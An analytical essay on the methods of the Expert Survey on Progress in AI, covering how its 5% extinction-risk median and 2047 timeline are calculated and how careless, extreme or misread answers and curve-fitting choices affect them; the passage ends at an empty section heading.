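# Low-effort answers, extreme answers and aggregation in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI

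## What does the survey ask, and how do its answers become headline numbers?

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), people who publish research on artificial intelligence forecast how fast the field will move and how good or bad the results will be for humanity. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Two of its findings are widely known outside the field: that the median AI researcher gives about a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and that machines will outdo people at every task by about 2047. Each figure summarizes more than a thousand answers, but the two are calculated in quite different ways, which affects whether hurried or outlandish answers could have produced them.

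The survey drew 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and much of the last increase came from inviting more people. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the 2022 and 2023 waves, found that researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions. According to the preprint of the same title (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the team had working addresses for 18,459 researchers in 2023 and offered them all $50, after a pilot in which the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. About 15% took part, and 95% of those finished the survey.

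In October 2025, Grace still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. They are now out as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the rest of the title ("uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought") suggests shorter timelines. AI Impacts describes this wave as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is odd because its 2023 wave had nearly 1,200 more respondents. The 2047 date comes from the 2023 wave. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first wave, had already reported the 5% median.

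### Percentages for risk

Much of the survey concerns a hypothetical threshold called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were also told to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the question is when such machines could exist, whether or not anyone uses them.

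One question about HLMI goes to every respondent: supposing that it will exist at some point, how good or bad will its overall impact on humanity be in the long run? Respondents divide 100% probability among five answers. The best is "extremely good", for which the survey's example is a rapid increase in human flourishing, and the worst is "extremely bad", for which the example is human extinction. The well-known 5% figure comes from the probability that respondents assign to the worst answer.

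AI Impacts also randomly assigns each respondent one of three extinction questions. The plainest version asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asks about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third adds a 100-year limit to the plainest version. A catastrophe from loss of control is one kind of catastrophe from AI advances, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. But in 2023 the median answer was 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the plainest version. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have affected the answers.

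None of these questions is about extinction alone. Respondents decide for themselves what counts as "extremely bad", and the extinction questions also include permanent disempowerment. Grace concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and adds that some respondents wrote in other catastrophes when given the chance.

### Median, mean and share

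The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. Suppose five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0%, 2%, 5%, 8% and 10%. The median and the mean are both 5%. If the last researcher answers 80% instead of 10%, the median is still 5%, because the middle answer hasn't changed, but the mean rises to 19%. Another common summary is the share of people whose answers reach some threshold. In this example, the share who answer at least 10% is one in five both before and after the change.

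The 2023 answers resemble the second set more than the first.

| 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Across the rows, the mean ranges from nearly twice the median to more than three times it. A minority of respondents giving very high answers would produce this pattern.

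For the five-way question, the medians taken together are not a coherent forecast. Each person's answers had to add up to 100%, and so do the means, which were 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9% from best outcome to worst. The medians were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to 75%. The 5% is only the middle answer for the worst outcome, considered separately from the other four.

Grace and colleagues report that 58% of respondents put the probability of the extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more. On the extinction questions, between 41% and 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the version of the question.

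Press reports have sometimes confused these summaries. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median answer as the researchers' shared view. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* was closer to the data, since a majority did give 5% or more. It also quoted Grace, who had told *New Scientist* that a general belief in a risk that is not minuscule is "much more telling than the exact percentage risk". On that reading, the share of researchers who gave 5% or more matters more than the median, and the mean matters least.

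### Curves for dates

A researcher who is unsure when something will happen has no single year to report, so AI Impacts asks for three pairs of a year and a probability, using one of two framings. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents say in how many years the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Under the fixed-years framing, they give the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Most other questions use 50 years instead of 40. This discrepancy began as a mistake in an earlier wave, and the team kept it so that the waves would stay comparable. The survey randomly assigns each respondent one framing, which they keep throughout.

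The two framings produce different aggregate forecasts, although a person with settled views should describe the same expectations under either. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group's aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, and the fixed-years group's after 34. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which framing is more accurate, and they weight the two equally.

The survey also splits respondents between two definitions of what machines must be able to do. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and another 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do every job better and more cheaply than people. HLMI concerns all tasks and FAOL all occupations. The difference looks slight, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

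To combine the answers, the team first turns each person's three pairs into a cumulative distribution function (CDF), a curve that gives the probability that the event has happened by each year. The three pairs are only three points on the curve, so the team fills in the rest by fitting a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters. It then averages everyone's curves year by year. AI Impacts calls the result the aggregate forecast, and the headline date is the year in which this averaged curve reaches 50%.

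If the five invented researchers' curves stand at 95%, 70%, 40%, 30% and 15% twenty years from now, the average is 50% and the headline would be "twenty years". But the median researcher is only at 40% by then and will not reach 50% until some later year, so the averaged curve gives an earlier date than the median researcher does.

A decent reason to average curves instead of dates is that extreme answers distort the result much less. Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" when asked for a number of years, and Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100,000,000 years. One such answer would add about 58,000 years to a plain average of 1,714 dates. With curves, it can lower the average probability that the event happens by any given year by only a small fraction of a percentage point.

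The 2023 aggregate forecast gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For FAOL the corresponding years are 2037 and 2116. A gap of almost seventy years between two such similar events is hard to believe as a considered opinion about the future. Grace and colleagues call it surprising and say they cannot account for it, though they point to differences in the questions. Unlike the HLMI group, the FAOL group was not told to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption, and it first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time. The 2047 date comes from only one of the two questions, and the other gives 2116.

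The word "median" causes some confusion here because it has two uses. The median of a probability curve is the year at which the curve reaches 50%, and Grace and colleagues use the word in this sense when they compare their 2047 with the "median year" of other forecasts. Readers can easily take it for the median of the respondents' answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for instance, attributes to the surveyed researchers "a median estimate of a 50 percent probability of HLMI by 2047", which sounds like the view of the researcher in the middle. The risk headline is a median of respondents' answers, but the timeline headline comes from a mean.

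Results from the first wave suggest how much the median answer and the aggregate forecast can differ in practice. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* lists 100 years as the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor. Grace and colleagues later recomputed the aggregate forecast for the same wave, and it reaches 50% in 2138, after about 122 years. Some of that difference may come from the framings, since only people in the fixed-probabilities group answered with a number of years.

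One reason to doubt the headline figures is that respondents may not have tried very hard. Those in the FAOL group had to give at least twenty-seven numbers about dates alone (three for each of four tasks, four occupations and FAOL itself). The survey takes about fifteen minutes and leaves the extinction questions for the end. If many people typed whatever came to mind, even a median of their answers summarizes noise.

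Extreme answers such as 0% or 90% are a separate concern, whether or not they are sincere. How extreme they are has little effect on the median but a large effect on the means in the table above, so it matters which a writer quotes. The timeline figures would raise a question of method even if every respondent had been careful and moderate, because the analysts chose which curves to fit and chose to average them. AI Impacts (2024) has itself published a report on this problem, Tom Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* If another reasonable procedure turns the same answers into a different year, then 2047 depends partly on the analysts' choice of procedure.

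## Did respondents answer carelessly?

A "low-effort" answer can come from someone who types any number to reach the end of the survey, someone who misunderstands the question, or someone who reads it properly and then guesses about a matter they have never considered. Numbers typed just to finish the survey carry no information about what researchers think. Someone who misreads the question gives a real opinion about a different question. A sincere guess is also a real opinion, though the respondent might not hold it a week later.

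### Clicking through

Grace and colleagues estimate that the 2023 survey took a median of 16 minutes. At that pace, the $50 reward works out to nearly $190 an hour, and it was the same however much thought went into the answers. The team counted 17,793 date questions answered by 2,752 people, or between six and seven each, and each question required three numbers. Someone who spent all 16 minutes on these questions would have had about 50 seconds per number, but respondents also had to read definitions and answer questions about risk. The median also doesn't show how quickly the fastest respondents finished, and they are the main concern.

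Still, respondents in a hurry could skip any question but one, which was easier than inventing a number. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered even the most skipped question, about how many years it would take to automate the job of AI researcher.

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace also cites the 95% of respondents who finished the survey in 2023. She uses the figure mainly to show that people unconcerned about risk did not quit partway through, and it supports that point well. By her calculation, the medians would still be 5% if all the missing answers had come from the least concerned people. The figure is weaker evidence that respondents answered carefully, because the $50 payment gave even careless respondents a reason to finish. In 2022 only 73% finished, and the medians on the risk questions were the same as in 2023.

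Better evidence comes from how answers vary with wording. People who ignore a question should give the same spread of numbers whatever it asks. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, the median answer in 2022 to the extinction question about losing control of AI was 10% and the mean was 20.5%, against 5% and 15.7% for the plainest version. The much larger 2023 wave had the same two medians and similar means. This pattern would be unlikely if respondents weren't reading the questions. It doesn't rule out a careless minority, such as the few percent of people who will endorse almost anything in a survey, a share the writer Scott Alexander calls the "lizardman constant".

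### Misreading the question

Mistakes are easiest to see in the date questions, because an answer there can contradict itself. The chance that something has happened within 20 years cannot be lower than the chance that it has happened within 10. In 2023, 206 of the 2,752 respondents (7.5%) gave probabilities that fell over time at least once, up from 38 of 711 (5.3%) in 2022. (Grace and colleagues put the 2023 number at 196 elsewhere in the same appendix.)

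These errors look more like misunderstanding than haste. The 206 people made the mistake 555 times, nearly three times each, and a typing error would not recur so often. Some of them also gave probabilities that added up to exactly 100%, as if they were dividing it among three periods. Grace and colleagues took this as a sign of "a continued misunderstanding" and so removed another 117 answers. They also dropped 568 incomplete answers and 116 that lacked a usable number. Altogether they discarded about 7.6% of the answers to date questions.

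The rules removed individual answers rather than respondents, so someone who misread three date questions still counts in the risk results. None of the rules removes a respondent for finishing too fast or for typing the same number everywhere.

On the extinction questions, the team found only two invalid answers among more than 2,600, both outside the range from 0 to 100. This doesn't show that people took more care there, because respondents gave only one number per question, so their answer couldn't contradict itself. The five-way question about the long-run impact of HLMI did not let respondents enter an invalid answer. Careless but valid answers therefore remain in the data on both kinds of risk question, and nobody knows how many there are. The 7.5% is a poor guide to their number, because it is easier to understand a question about one probability than a question about three that must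 rise over time.

Respondents may also have trouble with questions that ask for a single percentage. Grace and colleagues asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half as much of some input, such as funding or researchers' effort. Far more people than the team expected answered 0% or 100%, and the team suspects that some of them misunderstood the question. These unexpected answers were the only sign of a problem. Respondents seldom said they were confused. When about 1,345 of them rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserve, no more than 22 chose "I don't understand" for any one scenario.

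In the survey's defense, Grace says the team tested its questions on people who took the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant. Such interviews should catch a question that most people misread, though they can't show how attentively the 2,778 respondents read it. Based on this testing, Grace and colleagues suggest in their preprint two ways people might misread the questions about full automation. People may think FAOL requires employers to actually adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider feasibility. Or they may picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. Either misreading would push the FAOL date later than the HLMI date, so misreading could explain part of the gap.

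### Guessing on the spot

Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI or something similar would arrive, and 10.3% said so about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues cite these figures to reassure readers that few respondents had an ideological stake in the subject. In the survey, "a great deal" meant that the subject had been a particular interest, so for about nine in ten respondents it never had been.

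Opinions formed under these conditions may not be worth much as forecasts, as Alexander argues in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an *Asterisk* magazine article comparing the 2016 and 2022 waves. Both waves asked about the same 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay. Alexander worked out when AI had reached each one, if it had, and scored the forecasts. The 2016 respondents did well. Their forecasts were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and only one milestone, on the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range.

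The 2022 respondents did far worse. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had reached, all earlier than forecast. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. AI had reached some of the milestones before the survey. In 2019, for example, a program called Pluribus beat human poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion. All three of Alexander's judges agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series. The 2022 respondents expected AI to reach that milestone in 2027.

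Perhaps respondents assumed that nobody would ask them to predict the past, and decided that they had misunderstood the question. Alexander checks this with five milestones that, according to his judges, ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed. The forecasts for these were five, four, five, ten and nine years. The survey counted a task as feasible once a leading lab could do it in less than a year if it chose to, so the right answer was close to zero here too.

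His explanation is that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, and would choose the same number whenever they were asked. If nothing else affected their answers, every forecast date would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 waves. If respondents had a definite year in mind and learned nothing new, the dates would not have moved at all. The median milestone moved by three years. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts may have done well partly by luck, because AI happened to reach the tasks that sounded moderately hard after about the number of years that sounded moderate.

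Some of this is open to dispute, and Alexander himself calls the dating of milestones "hard and subjective". He counts writing simple sorting code in Python as done in 2021, though respondents expected it in 2025. But the question described a system given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. A researcher who knew that language models learn from large amounts of published code could reasonably have said that this had not happened yet. Each respondent also got only four of the tasks, chosen at random, so a computer vision specialist could be asked about poker. They might then answer wrongly because they had never heard of Pluribus, even if they read the question carefully.

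The order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach the milestones had a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. Alexander calls this abysmal, but still better than nothing.

He also draws on the gap between HLMI and FAOL, which was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. For comparison, he cites a 2010 poll in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals". Those respondents presumably read the question and knew what both words meant. Many had no settled opinion, so the friendlier word made them more likely to express support.

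If everyone had answered without reading the question, the forecasts from the HLMI and FAOL groups would have differed only by chance. Instead, they differed by at least 69 years, in the same direction, in three consecutive waves. This is evidence that many respondents were reading the question, and also that they had no firm date in mind.

The fixed-years effect is more ambiguous. It also appeared in all three waves, and in 2023 it doubled the expected wait for HLMI. But careless respondents could produce such a gap without thinking about AI, if they entered middling percentages under one framing and small round numbers of years under the other.

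In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace grants that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable", but she argues that the finding about extinction risk still holds because four differently worded risk questions gave similar medians. The medians do roughly agree, but similar medians are easier to get when so many people answer either 5% or 10%. On the plainest extinction question, the median was 5% even though 47% of people answered 10% or more, so at most about 3% can have chosen a number in between. On the loss-of-control version, 51% answered 10% or more and the median was 10%, so a difference of four percentage points in the share of respondents was enough to double the median.

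There is little evidence on whether individual researchers keep the same opinion from one year to the next. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar survey from 2019, which included 49 people who had also answered in 2016. Their forecast date for HLMI appeared to move from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people, chance could account for much of that. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every ESPAI wave from 2016 to 2023, but 2% in the full 2019 sample, which came from the same two conferences as the 2022 wave.

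### Whether more thought changes the answer

Grace has a good answer to the charge that activists produced the result. Some respondents said they had thought "very little" (the example was "I can't remember thinking about this") or only "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

If anything, this supports the criticism that respondents gave their figures without much thought, since people who had barely considered the question are enough on their own to produce the 5%.

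Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a higher median on the extinction questions, 9%. Thinking about the risk may raise people's estimates of it, or already worried people may think about it more. Grace and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, and surveying each person once can't separate the two. The comparison gives no sign that estimates fall sharply when researchers think harder, as they did in an experiment that had members of the public answer in the form "1 in X", though self-selection could be hiding a smaller decline.

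The journal paper's appendix also contains a more dramatic comparison, but it is unreliable because two tables conflict. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot or a great deal put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome of HLMI, against 34% of those who had thought little. In the next table, both groups have a median of 5% for the same outcome. With that median, at most half of the group that had thought more can have answered above 10%. The figures for extremely good outcomes conflict as well.

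The 71% also fits badly with the survey's overall results. If it were right, the two groups would together contain about 1,000 people who answered more than 10%. Only about 1,025 of all respondents answered 10% or more, so only about 25 of the roughly 970 people in neither group would have done so. The preprint by Grace and colleagues has the same figures in both tables, so the journal did not introduce the mistake. In the FAQ, Grace cites the preprint's version of the doubtful table when she writes that people who had thought more gave "similar and somewhat higher numbers". Her claim does not depend on that table, because the medians of 9% and 5% from the separate extinction questions also support it.

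## How far do answers of 0% and very high answers move the risk figures?

In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 25% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome of HLMI a probability of 0%, and 48% gave it 10% or more. The median was 5%, so nearly three quarters of respondents answered either 0% or at least twice the median.

AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) finds that the share of respondents who gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Those 9% accounted for at least 4.5 percentage points of the 2022 mean of 14%.

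The 2023 answers to the same question were less extreme. The thresholds that Grace and colleagues report divide respondents as follows.

| Probability of an extremely bad outcome, 2023 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 42% |
| 5% to just under 10% | 20% |
| 10% to just under 25% | 28% |
| 25% or more | 10% |

At most 36% of respondents can have answered exactly 0% that year, because 64% gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome.

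Respondents gave higher answers to the extinction questions and seem to have favored round numbers. Grace and colleagues report the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles for each version, which is 19 points for the plainest version, 29 for loss of control and 19.9 for the version with a 100-year limit. Few people would answer 19% or 29%, so the percentiles were most likely 1% and 20% for the plainest version, 1% and 30% for loss of control, and 0.1% and 20% for the 100-year version. If so, about a quarter of respondents to each version gave 1% or less, and about a quarter gave at least 20%.

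### The lizardman constant

Alexander introduced the lizardman constant in 2013 in *Lizardman's Constant Is 4%*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. Public Policy Polling telephoned Americans and asked whether shape-shifting reptilian people control the world, and 4% pressed the button for yes. Alexander doubts that many of them believed it. He suggests that some pressed the wrong button, some went along with a dignified voice, some were annoyed that the call interrupted their dinner, and some were joking. In the same poll, 13% said that Barack Obama was the Antichrist, as did 5% of his own voters. Alexander wishes pollsters would also ask an even sillier question, such as whether Obama is a hippopotamus, and subtract the share who say yes from their other results.

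The post is older than ESPAI and does not mention AI surveys. When Alexander later wrote about ESPAI in *Asterisk*, he attributed the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates to opinions formed on the spot, and his explanation did not involve jokers. Nobody seems to have published a lizardman objection to this survey, but one is easy to construct because the constant is about 4% and the famous median is 5%.

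The 5% in ESPAI is the probability of disaster given by the median researcher, and AI Impacts warns readers not to take it to mean that about 5% of researchers expect disaster. In its simplest form, the lizardman objection confuses the two. *Exposure to Lizardman is Lethal*, a later post by another writer, recommends treating 5% as 0% "on things involving large numbers of people", which is sensible if 5% of people say something odd. Anyone making the lizardman objection to ESPAI would have to explain away the 58% of respondents who gave a probability of at least 5%. Alexander concluded only that polls give a weak signal about very unpopular beliefs, and a belief that 58% of respondents hold is not unpopular among them.

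The problem is more serious for the mean, which a few people can move a long way by typing very large numbers. Alexander's post also describes an online survey that had linked climate skepticism to belief in conspiracy theories. Most of the link came from a couple of respondents who gave the most extreme answer to every question. He suspected that they were opponents of the skeptics trying to make the skeptics look foolish. Respondents to the AI survey could likewise answer 100% to alarm the public, or 0% because they think the subject is silly.

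The 4% figure may not be right for ESPAI. *Lizardmen are Not Constant*, a primer on survey data, argues that the rate depends on how a survey recruits people. It cites a Pew Research Center finding that 2% to 4% of respondents in opt-in polls repeatedly gave answers that didn't match the question, while the share in panels recruited by address rounded to zero. AI Impacts emailed private links to named researchers, which should keep out bots and outside pranksters, but not people who rush through the survey to collect the $50.

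The primer also points out that bogus respondents tend to say yes and to choose the first option on a list. The extinction questions have no list, only a number to fill in. The five-way question starts with "extremely good", so a careless respondent who put 100% on the first line would lower the mean for the worst outcome.

### Taking answers out

Suppose, as an illustration, that 4% of the 2023 respondents answered 95% to the five-way question's worst outcome without meaning it. Those answers would account for 3.8 points of the 9% mean. The remaining 5.2 points, spread over the remaining 96% of respondents, give a mean of 5.4%:

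(9 − 0.04 × 95) / 0.96 ≈ 5.4

This is about the largest effect that spurious answers of 95% could have had. One in ten respondents gave at least 25%, so if 4% of all respondents answered 95%, another 6% gave at least 25%. Even if everyone else gave the lowest answer their row in the table above allows, the mean would be about 9.1%, slightly above the real figure.

The same removal does less to the extinction questions, whose means start higher.

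| 2023 question | Median | Mean | Mean without the hypothetical 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome of HLMI | 5% | 9% | 5.4% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 12.9% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 11.0% |

About 12% of the answers to the plainest extinction question would have to be spurious 95s for their removal to bring the mean down to the median. That is three times Alexander's constant, so a handful of pranksters can't explain means this high. A sizeable minority of respondents entered large numbers, whatever they meant by them.

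The median of 5% is harder to lower. On the five-way question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%. The median would fall below 5% only if more than 15.6% of all respondents had given spurious answers, all of them 5% or higher. For the extinction questions taken together, Grace notes in AI Impacts' FAQ that the 45th percentile is also 5%. At least 55% of answers were therefore 5% or higher, and roughly one answer in ten would have to be removed before the median dropped.

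About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. By these figures, optimists made up more than half of the 58% of all respondents who did so.

The 10% median for loss of control is much weaker. Only 51.4% of respondents gave 10% or more, so removing just under 3% of the answers, all from the high side, would be enough to bring the median below 10%. Here the lizardman constant could make the difference. (Grace and colleagues sometimes describe these respondents as giving more than 10%, but in that case the median would also have been more than 10%.)

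Removing low answers raises the median. In 2022, 25% of respondents answered 0% and 48% gave at least 10%. Without the 0% answers, that 48% becomes 64% of those left, and the median rises from 5% to at least 10%. Removing slightly more than 4% of respondents from the bottom would have been enough to raise it that far. In 2023, only 38% gave at least 10%, so the same change would have required removing 24% of respondents, but only about 6% on the plainest extinction question.

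There is no good reason to discard only the zeros or only the high answers, but the two exercises together suggest how precisely to read the median. A modest amount of noise could move it from 5% to 10% or from 10% to 5%, but pushing it below 5% would take far more.

### Which summary people quote

The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the mean rose from 9% to 14% and then fell back to 9%. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

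Much of the rise in the mean could have come from an increase in high answers. Moving six respondents in every hundred from near 0% to 50% would add about three points to the mean, and the share giving at least 50% did grow by six points between 2016 and 2022. The median would barely change, which is useful if the new high answers are noise but would obscure a real increase in concern if they are sincere.

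It is doubtful that researchers became less worried in 2023, because the means barely moved on the two extinction questions asked in both years. Only 149 people answered one of these questions in 2022 and 162 the other, so a small change could easily have been missed, but a fall of a third, like the one on the five-way question, would probably have shown up.

AI Impacts has led with different figures in different waves. Its summary of the 2022 wave, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gives the 5% median, the 48% who answered at least 10% and the 25% who answered 0% side by side. On extinction, the abstract of the 2023 preprint gives only shares of respondents, with no median or mean. It first gives the 48% of optimists who answered at least 5%, then the share of all respondents who answered at least 10%, which was between 37.8% and 51.4% depending on the question.

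All of these summarize the same answers accurately, but "half of researchers see at least a 10% risk" sounds far more alarming than "the median researcher sees a 5% risk". Someone who wanted to reassure the public in 2022 could have said, just as accurately, that one researcher in four saw no risk at all. The claim that the *average* researcher gives a 5% chance is wrong if "average" means the mean, which was between 9% and 19% in 2023.

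Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' view that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and threats to privacy and labor rights. That may be a fair criticism of the questions, but it doesn't concern the arithmetic. The 5% headline figure is lower than any of the means, so it doesn't exaggerate the answers.

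### Are the extremes noise or belief?

Many of the zeros are probably sincere, or close to it. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists by Michael and colleagues, in which 64% of the 327 participants disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In a field where that opinion is common, it is not surprising that a quarter of respondents entered 0% for something like extinction.

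Taken literally, 0% means that the outcome is impossible, and few researchers can be so sure. Grace says in AI Impacts' FAQ that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. For the median this makes no difference, and for the mean hardly any. If every zero in 2022 had really meant 0.1%, the mean would have been higher by a fortieth of a percentage point. (It matters a great deal for the geometric mean of odds, which a single literal 0% drags down to zero.)

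The question about inputs to AI progress drew a surplus of 0% and 100% answers, and Grace and colleagues suspected a misunderstanding. This is only weak evidence that respondents also misunderstood the risk questions. An answer of 100% to the inputs question means that halving an input such as funding would have wiped out a decade of progress, which is hard to believe, but people do hold and defend the view that the chance of extinction is 0%.

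As for the high answers, most pessimists did not answer like people trying to cause trouble. Among respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave at least a 5% chance to an *extremely good* outcome. Someone trying to cause trouble would more likely have given 100% to the worst outcome.

The high answers to the extinction questions are harder to trust because they seem to conflict with answers to the five-way question, which nearly all the same people answered. The mean across the three extinction versions was about 16.6%, but the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. The survey gave human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome, so one would expect the broader category to get at least as much probability. Some respondents may have been thinking of disasters caused by AI that falls short of HLMI, or may not have considered permanent disempowerment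 extremely bad. The format also seems likely to have affected the answers, since respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes in the five-way question but entered a single number in the extinction questions.

The format of a question can change the answers enormously. In *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues asked college graduates for the probability of an AI catastrophe in two ways. One group first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the other group's. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

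Grace replies in the FAQ that 5% would be an odd way to write a minuscule number. A respondent who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would choose 0% or 1%. She adds that many people gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those were also clumsy attempts at tiny probabilities. If the 25th percentile on the 100-year question was indeed 0.1%, respondents weren't restricted to whole numbers anyway.

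She adds that, as far as she knows, the effect has been seen only once, and that the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones. This caution is reasonable, because an example like lightning may lead people to think the right answer is very small. The experiment also changed the examples and the answer format together, so the drop could have come from either. Grace and colleagues expect AI researchers, with their quantitative training, to be less easily swayed than the public. In Karger and colleagues' forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, not far from ESPAI's figure, though experienced forecasters with strong records gave 0.38%.

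Grace's first argument works well against the idea that respondents had a tiny number in mind and wrote it down badly, but less well if they had no number in mind. Someone who forms an opinion while reading the question may sincerely answer 5% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 100,000 after reading about lightning. AI Impacts could test this by giving the "1 in X" version to a random group of researchers, as it already does with other changes of wording.

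## How far do the timeline dates depend on the way answers are combined?

The 2047 date for HLMI depends on which kind of curve the analysts fit to each respondent's three answers and how they combine the curves.

### From three answers to a curve

Analysts can't combine the raw answers directly, because some respondents gave probabilities and others gave years. So the analysts first fit a curve to each person's answers, which gives a probability for any year.

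Grace and colleagues use gamma curves, which have two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one that stretches the curve along the time axis. For each respondent they choose the pair of numbers that makes this sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

Here the p's are the respondent's three probabilities and the q's are the curve's probabilities in the same years.

A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two of a respondent's three answers exactly but will match the third only by chance. For HLMI, the median answers under the fixed-probabilities framing were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after about 53 years, close to the median answer of 50. If someone gave the same first two answers but put 90% at 150 years, the same curve would give a 99.95% chance by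 then. A gamma curve could fit that third answer better only by fitting the first two less closely.

Misses this large do occur in the data. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the curve fitted to their answers gives 99.98%. Adamczewski calculates that the fit multiplied this person's odds by 777.

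The sum of squares gives such an error little weight. A curve that overshoots a 90% answer can miss by at most 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the sum, the same amount as a curve that gives 60% where the respondent said 50%. Adamczewski therefore prefers log loss, which penalizes false certainty. Under log loss, turning 90% into 99.98% is penalized about 26 times as much as turning 50% into 60%. He estimates informally that the squared-error method fits more than 15% of the answers extremely badly. He also notes that the survey's choice of the gamma family was never justified.

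None of this changes the aggregate forecast much. Adamczewski tried log loss, two other standard families of curves, and curves of his own design that pass through all three points, and the averaged curve hardly moved. He says he does not fully understand why, but notes that most of the gamma fits were acceptable. Part of the reason is probably that the average is taken over probabilities, and the error in his example is only ten percentage points on that scale. If 15% of respondents had errors of that size, all in the same direction and the same year, the average would move by 1.5 points.

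The curves also limit the effect of respondents who wrote "never", which the team entered as 100,000,000 years in 2023. In 2022 it had used the largest number anyone else gave. For a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 70 years but the mean was about 784,000. Fewer than one "never" in a hundred answers is enough to produce that mean. Grace and colleagues report that, with averaged curves, the results do not depend on the exact number they substituted.

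However, the method does alter the answers of people who wrote "never". Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so none can represent a belief that the event may never happen. Suppose someone gives the median FAOL answers of 40 years for 10% and 70 years for 50%, then writes "never" for 90%. The best-fitting gamma curve passes through the first two points and reaches 90% after about 112 years. So few people wrote "never" that this can hardly affect the headline dates.

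### Averaging the curves

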